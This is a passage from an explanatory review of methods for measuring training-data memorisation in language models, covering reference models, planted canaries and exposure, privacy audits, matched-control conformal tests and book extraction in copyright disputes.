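Here D is the size of the dataset, C is the model's capacity, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve. The paper prints the fraction as C/D, but with these constants that would predict near-perfect guessing on an unlimited dataset. With D/C, the score is near 1 for small datasets and falls to 0.5 for very large ones, which matches the researchers' description.

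The formula was tested by training two larger models on datasets of the sizes it predicted would give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95.

| Predicted F1 | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.534 | 0.546 |
| 0.75 | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

The formula predicts the overall decline well but misses by 4 and 9 points in the middle. Morris and colleagues describe the predictions as generally within 1.5 points, which is true of only two of the six. They conclude that the method can't work on the average training string of a modern language model, which typically trains on at least 100 tokens per parameter.

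This conclusion applies to a method with a very crude reference. As *TRAP* points out, a single cut-off compares every string with the same fixed number. That works for uniform random strings because they all have the same true code length, so the string with the lowest loss has the most excess bits. In natural text, a stock phrase has low loss whether or not the model trained on it, and an unusual sentence can have high loss even after the model has trained on it.

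Better reference models reveal more memorisation. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained reference models on random halves of a set of web pages. For each page, it compared the tested model's loss with the losses of reference models that had trained on the page and those that had not. It measured success by AUC, the probability that a random training page scores higher than a random unseen one (0.5 is chance).

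Using more reference models helped up to a point. For a model with 140 million parameters, going from one reference to eight raised the AUC by 13%, and going from eight to 64 raised it by another 8%. Doubling from 128 to 256 made almost no difference. With 128 references, models trained for a single pass on 20 tokens per parameter had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.70, so they could still contain detectable information about their training pages.

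The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because 20 tokens per parameter is well below 100 and they measure success differently. But in Morris and colleagues' formula, the score depends only on the ratio of data to capacity. Hayes and colleagues kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed and still found large differences between model sizes, with an AUC of 0.699 for an 85-million-parameter model and 0.547 for one with 489 million. They had expected similar results at every size and could offer only tentative explanations.

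### A reference for a particular purpose

*TRAP* describes how the choice of reference determines which kinds of knowledge are discounted. Against a uniform distribution, everything a model has learned counts as memorisation. A general language model discounts grammar and common phrases. But if the tested model has been fine-tuned on half of a set of medical cases, a general reference doesn't capture what such cases have in common, so the tested model can seem to have memorised even cases it wasn't trained on. A reference model trained the same way on the other half discounts that shared knowledge too.

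The researchers tested this by fine-tuning models on student essays with a penalty whenever the model gave a token much more probability than the reference did. When the reference was the original pretrained model, the penalty applied to everything the model could learn from the essays. The fine-tuned model became worse at predicting new essays, while its memorisation of names and other personal details hardly changed. A reference trained on the other half of the essays gave the best trade-off between reducing memorisation and predicting new essays well.

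Even a reference model trained on a separate half of the data can hide memorisation if the same private detail appears in both halves. Both models may then memorise the detail, so comparing them no longer reveals the memorisation. The same can happen when a model that has memorised a detail is used as the reference for another model. *TRAP* gives this as a reason to avoid reusing models as references when details recur.

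### The same model after other prefixes

A researcher with only one trained model could use that model as its own reference. This is the idea behind *prior-aware memorisation*, the substitute for retraining that Tiwari and colleagues propose. For a training passage with prefix a and suffix s, the score is

ratio = q(s | a) / average of q(s | b)

where the average is over unrelated prefixes b, drawn at random from the training data. A passage counts as memorised only if the suffix is likely enough after its own prefix and the ratio is also high enough. For suffixes of four tokens, the researchers required a probability above 1%. They set the threshold for the ratio separately for each model, using its average over ordinary phrases such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon".

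This measure takes far less compute than a left-out baseline because it needs no extra training, only the probability of each suffix after 5,000 sampled prefixes. On the 50 passages that the researchers also tested by retraining, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.65, so the measure is useful for finding passages worth checking but not for measuring how many bits a model has stored.

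Up to 90% of the short named entities that large models were likely to reproduce failed the second test. "Saginaw Bay", for example, had a ratio of only 2.9 after a prefix about a tributary, while "Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358 in its passage. The researchers also tested 1,000 passages that each occur only once in the training data. About 40% of those that passed the first test still counted as common text. As models grew, they could reproduce more passages, but the share that counted as memorised generally fell.

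The measure's main weakness, its failure to allow for rules that link a suffix to its prefix, has a simple mathematical form. For a model that has learned p perfectly, the logarithm of the ratio is

log2 [p(s | a) / p(s)]

The *mutual information* between prefix and suffix is the average number of bits of information the prefix gives about the suffix. In the 1,024-string language it is 10 bits, although the ideal generaliser has no excess bits.

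Natural text contains many rules of this kind. For example, the opening of a contract may give the names that appear in its final line. Tiwari and colleagues report a ratio of 4,052, one of their highest, for "South Atlantic Sea Zone", but the prefix already contains "Sea Zone", which may explain part of the ratio. Their high-scoring longer passages include a series of database records whose layout is easy to continue. The limitations they list cover the choice of threshold and models trained further after pretraining, but not suffixes that follow from their prefixes by a rule.

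An experiment in *TRAP* shows how a different reference could handle such a case. *TRAP* generated files on fictional job applicants, each with a portal number that followed from other details in the file by an unstated rule. With the simplest rule, the models learned to work out numbers for new applicants and memorised almost none. With four harder rules, they never learned the rule and memorised numbers instead. The prior-aware ratio could be high either way, because an applicant's number is likely after their own file and unlikely after someone else's. A reference trained on other applicants would have learned the simple rule, so it would also give the right number a high probability and the score would be low.

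The prior-aware measure can also miss real memorisation, because its reference is the tested model itself, which has trained on the memorised string. If the model has stored a suffix so strongly that it becomes likely after many prefixes, the average in the denominator rises too, which limits the score. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is why their scores levelled off for the passages that depended most on training.

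The ratio also can't get very high for common suffixes. Since no probability can exceed 1, the ratio is at most 1 divided by the suffix's average probability. Suppose a model trained on medical records gives "type 2 diabetes" an average probability of 5%. Even if the model has perfectly memorised one patient's link to that diagnosis, which may appear in only one record, the ratio is at most 20, compared with thousands for some rare names.

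## Can strings with known probabilities be planted in natural text?

Researchers can plant a string of known probability, called a *canary*, in natural text even though nobody knows the true probability of the text around it. Suppose they pick nine digits at random and insert "The random number is 281265017" into a collection of news articles before training. Every nine-digit sequence was equally likely, so the digits have a true code length of log2 10^9 = 29.9 bits, whatever the true distribution of the articles. If the trained model encodes the digits in far fewer bits, it has almost certainly stored something about them.

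### Ranking the planted string

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure for canaries called *exposure*:

exposure = log2 |R| − log2 rank

Here |R| is the number of strings the researcher could have planted, and the rank is the canary's position when those strings are sorted from most to least probable under the model. A nine-digit canary has an exposure of 29.9 bits if it ranks first, 19.9 bits if it ranks thousandth and 1 bit if it ranks halfway down. Carlini and colleagues planted the number above in 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small LSTM on the result. The model gave the planted number the highest probability of the billion possible numbers.

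The ranking controls for things that affect a string's probability whether or not the model trained on it. The candidates for a canary all have the same opening words and the same number of digits, so neither can affect the rank. The model may still give some digits higher probability than others. In this experiment it gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, although the planted number began with 2. Choosing the canary at random accounts for these differences, because they are as likely to lower its rank as to raise it. If planting the canary had no effect on the model, every rank is equally likely, and the chance of an exposure of at least K bits is 2^−K, apart from rounding and ties.

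Excess bits have the same limit, and they can never exceed exposure. If a canary has rank r, then r candidates are at least as probable as the canary. Their probabilities sum to at most 1, so the canary's probability is at most 1/r and its excess is at most log2 |R| − log2 r, which is its exposure. In the experiment, the planted string had a code length of 14.6 bits, so the digits had at least 15.3 excess bits, compared with an exposure of 29.9. The probability of a result this extreme arising by chance is at most about 1 in 40,000 based on the excess, and is 1 in a billion based on the exposure.

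Exposure is therefore the more sensitive test but a worse measure of how much the model has stored. A model that made the planted number only 1% more probable than each of the others would give it the maximum exposure and almost no excess bits. The number ranked second in the experiment, 281265117, had a code length of 18.6 bits, or at least 11 excess bits, although nobody had planted it. It differs from the canary in one digit, so some of what the model had stored also raised the probability of similar numbers.

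Ranking a billion candidates takes a lot of computation, and ranking every candidate becomes impossible for longer secrets. A researcher can compare the canary with a random sample of candidates instead, but a sample of a million can't show an exposure much above 20 bits. To estimate higher exposures, Carlini and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the code lengths of the sampled candidates and extrapolated. The resulting estimate can exceed the true maximum, and it depends on the curve's shape where there is no data. It worked well in a test with about 2^30 possible secrets, where they could always extract a canary with an estimated exposure above 33 bits and never one below 31.

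Low exposure values are weak evidence of memorisation, because the median is 1 bit and the mean about 1.4 even without any memorisation. Exposure also depends on the set of candidates, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out, so 10 bits is the maximum for a secret with 1,024 possibilities but far below the maximum for a nine-digit number. Carlini and colleagues measured an exposure of 10 bits in Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, for a canary of random words inserted 10,000 times among billions of word sequences. This means only that the canary ranked in the top thousandth of the candidates, although they describe it as 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative. Canaries that made up about one in a billion sequences had negligible exposure.

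### A coin flip for each string

A researcher can also get exact probabilities without knowing how likely a string's contents are. They prepare a list of strings, flip a fair coin for each one and plant the string only if the coin lands heads. After training, they use the model's probabilities to guess which strings it trained on. If the model has stored nothing about the strings, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, and the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution. The probability of getting at least 65 out of 100 right, for example, is then about 0.2%.

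The strings can be anything, including real prose, because the randomness comes from the coin flips. The coin flips also guarantee that the training and held-out examples come from the same source, which the swap test for images requires.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, used coin flips to check claims of *differential privacy*. A training method has this property if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance called δ. Ignoring δ, nobody can guess a coin flip correctly with a probability above

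e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

The maximum chance of a correct guess is 50% when ε is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 4. A high share of correct guesses therefore puts a lower limit on ε. Earlier audits required training a model hundreds of times to estimate such probabilities. Steinke and colleagues proved that many independent coin flips in a single run can work nearly as well, even though all the strings affect the same model. The auditor may also decline to guess when unsure.

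They tested the method on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 canaries. The training methods guaranteed that ε was at most 1, 2, 4 or 8, and the audits showed that it was at least 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 respectively. In these audits, the auditor could see every training step and used artificial updates as canaries, each affecting a single parameter, which are much easier to detect than images. With ordinary images and access only to the finished model, the results were weaker and depended heavily on the number of canaries, because too few gave little statistical confidence and too many may have exceeded what the model could memorise. They also tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge makes the stated 95% confidence too high.

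*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant in which the researcher plants one canary from each of many sets and the auditor guesses which canary was planted from each set. With K canaries in a set, a blind guess is right with probability 1/K. Exposure is similar to this test with one very large set.

### Planting real passages in large models

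*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used random insertion in pretraining language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text, with and without planted texts. These texts included passages from books, invented biographies and questions from standard tests of language models. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, using fewer of these levels for smaller collections. To keep the counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the texts to be planted. The planted texts totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

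Apart from the number of copies, the groups differ only by chance. The difference in average code length between texts planted once and texts left out therefore estimates the average effect of training on one copy. This left-out baseline for a group requires only one trained model, but it can't score individual documents.

The table shows how well the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens, separated planted texts from those left out. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance.

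| Copies planted | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A single copy probably left a small trace on average. Wei and colleagues call the single-copy results near-random, which is true for anyone trying to decide about one text. But they aimed for more than 1,000 single-copy texts, and with groups that large the AUCs would be two to three standard errors above chance.

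Loss was also more sensitive than the verbatim test. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus had a significantly lower loss on Wikipedia passages planted four times than on passages it had never seen, but it didn't reproduce planted passages significantly more often until they were planted 16 times.

The same number of copies generally had less effect in the larger corpus, and Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus. When they planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. A model that saw the texts only in the last quarter memorised them more than one that saw them throughout. The result of a canary test therefore depends on how many copies are planted and when, and a researcher who plants all the canaries near the end will overestimate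 how much the model retains from earlier in training.

The biographies combine random and predictable details. An identification number is random, so a model can't work it out from the rest of the biography. But a name often suggests a nationality, and models trained without the biographies could guess some nationalities from the name alone. So a correct nationality is much weaker evidence of memorisation than a correct identification number.

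### Random strings and ordinary text

The main weakness of canaries made of random digits or words is that they don't resemble the text people usually want to know about. A model can't predict them from anything else it has learned, so memorising them lowers its training loss more than memorising ordinary text would. Carlini and colleagues recommend such strings for estimating worst-case memorisation and more ordinary ones for the average case. They also tested their method on real secrets by training models on the emails of employees at the energy company Enron, and extracted three of ten credit card and social security numbers. This result supports using random digits to stand in for other numbers, but not for prose. The Enron numbers were also not drawn uniformly at random, so their exposure doesn't give an exact probability.

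Even when a model memorises a strange string well, its ordinary outputs may not reveal it. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) studied the case where an organisation trains a model on private records and publishes only text that the model generates. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on film reviews and other short texts, adding each of 1,000 canaries with a probability of 50%. With access to the model, they could identify planted canaries more reliably when the canaries were more improbable. With only the generated text, detection at first improved as the canaries became more improbable, but it fell towards chance for the most improbable ones. The model had stored these strings but seldom generated anything like them when asked for a film review.

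Their solution was a canary that begins with words from a real record and continues with an improbable ending sampled from the original Mistral-7B at a high temperature. The ordinary opening makes the model more likely to begin generating similar text, and the ending gives it something distinctive to memorise. They varied the length of the opening while keeping the overall improbability of the 50-word canaries about the same. For film reviews, the AUC using only generated text was 0.673 with no ordinary opening, 0.760 with a 30-word opening and 0.741 when the whole canary was ordinary. For news articles, it was 0.692 with no ordinary opening, 0.716 with a 20-word opening, which was the best result, and 0.676 when the whole canary was ordinary.

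With about 500 canaries planted and 500 left out, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so the mixed canaries' advantage over completely ordinary ones is uncertain for film reviews. The mixed canaries are also designed to leave traces in generated text, so good results with them don't show how well a model remembers real reviews. They keep much of a canary's usefulness, because the coin flips are exact and a researcher can compute the probability of each ending from the frozen model, with a correction for the samples that Meeus and colleagues rejected as too probable or too improbable.

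In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) moved further from random strings by having GPT-4o invent events and write about them as news reports, blog posts, encyclopedia articles, social media posts and company documents. They then trained open models on batches of about 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. Before training, the models could reproduce almost none of the last 50 tokens of these documents. After enough repetition, they could reproduce the documents they had trained on, but still not the held-out ones.

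Questions about the events gave a less clear result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about two-thirds of the events and tested it with four-choice questions about all of them.

| Questions about | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in training | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| Held-out events | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about (second row). The gains differ by half a point, with a standard error of at least 1.7 points, so the experiment found no clear evidence that the model had learned facts about particular events. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that it mainly learned general patterns in the fiction. Some of the questions were also poor tests. The phrase "Western and Eastern" appeared as an answer choice in almost a third of them, often where it made no sense,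 and part of the improvement came from the model no longer choosing it.

Researchers cannot calculate the probability of an invented fact as they can for nine random digits. For a particular name, they would need GPT-4o's exact probabilities, summed over every outline and document that could have led to it. The names are also not uniformly random. One question offers both "Lila Sorvino" and "Dr. Lila Harrington" as possible answers, so a model that has learned which names are common in this fiction could do better than chance without having been trained on the event. Choosing at random which events to plant would still give an exact test of whether training on an event made a difference. The test would have to treat each event as one unit, because questions about the same event are related. With only about 100 events, it could easily miss a small effect.

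## Can matched held-out text replace the true distribution?

Planting text at random works only for researchers who control a model's training data. Anyone studying a finished model needs another way to find out how predictable a passage would have been if the model hadn't been trained on it. Cooper and colleagues propose scoring training passages and similar passages that the model can't have seen in the same way. They call a training passage memorised only if it scores higher than unseen text plausibly could. The unseen passages are *matched controls*, and their scores replace the true distribution.

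A deliberately crude experiment shows why the controls matter. The researchers gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the chat version of an open model, the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 newer entries, and asked it to repeat them. It repeated 70.1% of the training openings exactly and 70.6% of the newer ones, because the prompt contained the text it had to copy. Without the newer entries, the first result could have been mistaken for strong evidence of memorisation.

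According to Cooper, the copyright study that counted five-word matches had a subtler version of this problem. For each excerpt of a book, GPT-4o wrote a summary about half as long, and a fine-tuned model then tried 100 times to write the excerpt from the summary. A book with 300 excerpts would therefore produce 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. A five-word match between any output and any part of the book counted towards the total. The summaries often contained phrases from the book, and the study's filter removed only overlaps of five words or more. The study reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. It did not run the same procedure on a book published after training, which would have shown how much of this could happen without memorisation.

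### Ranking a passage against unseen text

Cooper and colleagues use a *conformal test*, a standard statistical method based on ranks. To test a training passage s, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Fix the model, the prompts and the scoring method before looking at any scores. In the main experiments, the prompt is the 50 tokens before the passage, and the score is the probability the model gives to the passage after that prompt.
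2. Collect N controls that the model has not seen, choosing them in the same way as the training passages and matching their source, format and length.
3. Score s and all the controls, then compute

p-value(s) = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

4. Call s memorised if its p-value is no higher than α, the false-positive rate chosen in advance.

For example, if two of 99 controls score at least as high as the passage, its p-value is 3/100, or 3%. This is significant at α = 5% but not at α = 1%.

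Under this rule, a passage must score higher than the j-th highest control, where j is α(N + 1) rounded down to a whole number. A tie is not enough. With 5,000 controls and α = 0.1%, j is 5, so the passage must score higher than the fifth-highest control.

The guarantee comes from symmetry. If s is an unseen passage chosen in the same way as the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The test counts it as memorised only if it takes one of the top j places, which has probability j/(N + 1), never more than α. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The swap test for images relies on the same symmetry, but it tests a whole training set at once, whereas the conformal test gives a result for each passage.

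### What 5,000 controls can certify

With N controls, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(N + 1), even if the passage scores far above every control. For 5,000 controls, the minimum is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. A researcher who sets α below this minimum will never call any passage memorised.

A conformal test with 5,000 controls can't give a p-value below about 0.02% for any single passage, which corresponds to 12.3 excess bits. When the true process is known, the 2^−K bound from the no-hypercompression inequality has no such floor and requires no controls. A conformal test would need about 134 million controls to match that bound for 27 excess bits.

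The difference is just as large when a researcher tests many passages. Keeping the probability of even one false positive among 5,000 passages below 0.1% would require about five million controls if the researcher corrects for multiple tests by dividing α by the number of passages. If the process that generated the text is known, a threshold of 23 excess bits would be enough.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of controls a researcher might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and α = 0.1%, the threshold's true false-positive rate lies between 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of possible sets. It exceeds the certified 0.1% for 44% of them.

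The conformal test also applies one threshold to every passage, so it shares a weakness with the single loss cut-off used in membership inference. At a threshold of 8.9 × 10^−6, or 16.8 bits, a stock phrase with a true code length of 15 bits would be flagged as memorised even if the model had stored nothing about it. An unusual passage with a true code length of 100 bits would be missed even if the model had stored 80 of those bits. The controls also contain stock phrases, so the false-positive rate accounts for them, but it applies to the whole population of passages rather than to any particular one.

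### Wikipedia before and after the cutoff

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023. Their controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or 50.

In the usual verbatim test, the model reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token endings from its training data. It reproduced 91 of the 5,000 unseen endings, and adding one to both counts gives a false-positive floor of 92/5,001, or 1.84%. With 50-token endings, the rate for training passages was 0.74% and the floor was 0.04%, based on a single match.

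The verbatim test is pass or fail, so it doesn't show how close a passage came to passing. The researchers also computed the probability of each ending when the model samples from its 40 most likely tokens at every step. They set a threshold on this probability at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last column of the table shows the share of training passages above the threshold, minus this 0.1%.

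| Length of ending | Reproduced, training | False-positive floor | Probability threshold | Memorised, after subtracting 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 0.95 | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 8.9 × 10^−6 | 2.64% |

The model reproduced ten times as many short endings as long ones, but the long endings gave more evidence of memorisation. A capable model can predict some unseen 10-token endings almost with certainty, so the ending of a training passage needs a probability above 95% to stand out. Very few unseen 50-token endings are at all likely, so even a probability of one in 100,000 is unusual.

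The controls also help compare models of different sizes, because larger models tend to predict unseen text better too. In a version of the experiment that sampled from the full vocabulary, the shares for 50-token endings were 2.74%, 3.68% and 3.70% for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, at a false-positive rate of about 0.08%. The two larger models differed clearly only at less strict thresholds.

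### When the controls are wrong

The guarantee depends on the controls being both unseen and comparable, and violating these two conditions has opposite effects. If some controls contain text from the training data, the model may have memorised it. Those controls then score too high, which raises the threshold and hides memorisation in the passages under test.

In the Wikipedia experiment, an exhaustive check with the help of AI agents showed that 12 of the 5,000 controls (0.24%) reused older text. One of them was the only 50-token control that the model had reproduced exactly. At the strictest possible setting, where a passage has to beat every control, removing these 12 raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06%.

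Controls that are harder to predict than the training passages cause the opposite error. Entries from 2024 may describe people and events that don't appear in the training data, so they could be harder to predict than older unseen entries. The threshold would then be too low and the real false-positive rate higher than the certified one. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found such shifts in the datasets used to evaluate membership inference. Randomly choosing which texts to plant, as in the Hubble experiment, avoids the problem, but dates are often the only way to find unseen text for a finished model.

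The type of control text also matters. If the controls were ordinary prose, the test would wrongly classify the 31-digit answer to 2^100 as memorised in any model that can do the calculation. The answer would not stand out among other calculations of similar difficulty. Choosing controls, like choosing a reference model, therefore means deciding what to treat as general knowledge.

Sometimes no held-out text closely matches the text being tested. Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of large models, and there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare them with. Cooper and colleagues suggest using other unseen mysteries, or a broad range of English prose, and stating clearly that the comparison is looser.

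The model may still have memorised a passage that fails the test. It might reproduce the passage after a different prompt, or the passage might be so unusual that its probability remains low even after the model has stored much of it. The test limits false positives but does not measure how much memorisation it misses.

### Books by the same author

Copyright disputes usually concern how much of one particular book a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues matched four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. They divided each book into overlapping windows, each made up of a 50-token prompt and a 50-token ending, and computed the probability of every ending. For each older book, they set a threshold at the highest probability found in the matching newer book, rounded up to a power of ten. They then measured the share of the older book's characters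 in endings above this threshold.

| Book in training data | Newer book used as control | Threshold | Share above threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^−21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^−27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^−24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
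| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^−24 | almost none | almost none |

These thresholds are code lengths of roughly 70 to 90 bits, or 1.4 to 1.8 bits per token. None of the new books' own prose was more predictable than that, but more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* was.

Quotations were a bigger problem here because a single one can set the threshold for a whole book. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and includes lines from *The Hunger Games*, both of which the model had seen. The researchers inspected the highest-scoring passages in each newer book, used the language model Claude to search for earlier sources, and had a person check every passage before removing it. Removing a passage can only lower the threshold, so removing one by mistake would make the older book look more memorised.

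The book results have no certified false-positive rate. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so thousands of windows are not thousands of independent controls. Treating whole books as the units would leave only one control for each book. Two unseen books by the same author are equally likely to contain the more predictable passage, so a single window above the threshold is weak evidence. *Killer Instinct* had only one such window. The case for the other three books depends on how much of their text exceeded the threshold and by how wide a margin.

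The book *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, but its scores look almost the same as those of a book that wasn't. This suggests that a book can be in the training data without becoming detectably memorised.

### Memorised but almost impossible to extract

A passage can clear its threshold and still have almost no chance of appearing in the model's output. If the model gives a passage probability q after a certain prompt, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is

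1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a small probability q of producing a passage, it takes about 3/q attempts to have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Memorisation depends on how much training raised a passage's probability, while extraction depends on the passage's final probability, so the two can differ. Suppose training raised the probability of a 50-token passage from 10^−40 to 10^−15. The model would have stored about 83 bits about the passage, but sampling would still be very unlikely to produce it. A model can also easily produce a common 10-token phrase that it never memorised.

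Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorised" only if it clears the matched threshold and is also almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. Their example of 100,000 attempts requires a probability of at least 3 × 10^−5 per attempt. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets this standard verbatim, compared with 68.5% that counts as memorised. If up to five tokens may differ, the share rises to 18.7%.

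Morris and colleagues found a similar gap in their own models. In some cases, they could identify training sequences with an F1 score of 0.97 even though the models completed none of them exactly.

How much text someone can extract also depends on the method. Beam search, which develops many possible continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, using about as much compute as 20 samples per passage. The recovered text included 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed.

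All these figures assume that the user already has the preceding 50 tokens of the book. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared this kind of prompt with ordinary sentences that did not occur in the training data. After ordinary sentences, at most 0.03% of outputs were full matches of 50 tokens or more, compared with 0.14–0.52% after prompts from training documents. With no prompt, the models reproduced about as much training text as after training prompts, or more, in three of the four pairings of model and corpus. But most of it was licences, code and templates that appear many times in the data.

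The distinction could decide whether a model itself infringes copyright. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that a German court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures at issue. US courts had not yet ruled on the question. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward, although they find this unsatisfying as policy. Under that test, the 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would probably matter more than the 68.5%.

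### The dispute over converging rates

Morris and colleagues are more sceptical about extraction as evidence of memorisation, mainly because of their results on FineWeb. Given the first 32 tokens of each sequence, models with very small training sets completed every training sequence, while those with the largest sets did hardly better on training sequences than on 10,000 unseen ones. They attribute this near-equal performance to generalisation.

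Both groups agree that reproducing a training passage doesn't prove memorisation by itself. Morris and colleagues' experiment is a matched comparison, and its controls are in one respect better than the Wikipedia ones, because its training and test sequences came from the same collection, while the Wikipedia text came from different years. Under Cooper and colleagues' rule, equal completion rates for training and test sequences give no grounds for calling the completed training sequences memorised.

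Cooper and colleagues argue that the conclusion is too broad, because a negative result for one extraction method and one dataset doesn't show that extraction is unreliable in general. They also point out that Morris and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates of training text from the test set. Morris and colleagues deduplicated their sequences carefully, but a filter for exact copies can miss sequences that differ by a few words.

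Near-duplicates could produce the convergence even if the model does not generalise to new text. Suppose 1% of the sequences in a corpus come from slightly different versions of the same few licences. A model that has memorised the licences will complete 1% of its training sequences and 1% of the unseen ones, although every completion depends on memorised text.

Researchers have found text of this kind in the corpora they examined. *Train Once, Answer All (2025)* describes a repeat of Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment using OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Many of the training sequences the model could complete were licences or other boilerplate, including a copyright notice dated 2013. Deleting exact copies of such a notice would not remove any version with a different year.

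The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Cooper and colleagues treat a passage as seen if the training data contains anything close enough to it, so completing a slightly altered licence counts as memorisation. If the true data-generating process includes copying, learning a widely repeated licence counts as generalisation.

It is also hard to decide what counts as close enough. Cooper and colleagues direct the same criticism at Liu and colleagues, but the latter had already traced many completions to near-duplicates and argued that no single length of overlap can define what a model has seen. They also built fine-tuning data that shared no long run of tokens with chosen texts but still taught a model to complete them. This is unlikely to happen by accident, because building such data requires already having the texts, but it shows that a filter based on matching runs of tokens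 can miss what a model has effectively been taught.

The two sides also tested different situations. Morris and colleagues studied models with at most 1.6 billion parameters and short, deduplicated sequences, and they say their results may not carry over to other data or training set-ups. Their finding is an average, so it allows for exceptions such as the Japanese sequence that one of their models memorised. Cooper and colleagues studied much larger models, using Wikipedia and published books, which people quote and copy widely. A large model could memorise much of *The Da Vinci Code* and still retain almost no extractable text from a typical web page that it saw once.

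Cooper and colleagues have shown that near-duplicates distorted their own Wikipedia controls, but not that near-duplicates explain the FineWeb result. A researcher could test this by dividing both the training and the test sequences into those with a near-duplicate elsewhere in the training data and those without. If the models completed test sequences only when a near-duplicate existed, contamination would explain the test rate. If they completed training and test sequences without near-duplicates equally often, those completions would come from generalisation. Neither paper reports this comparison.
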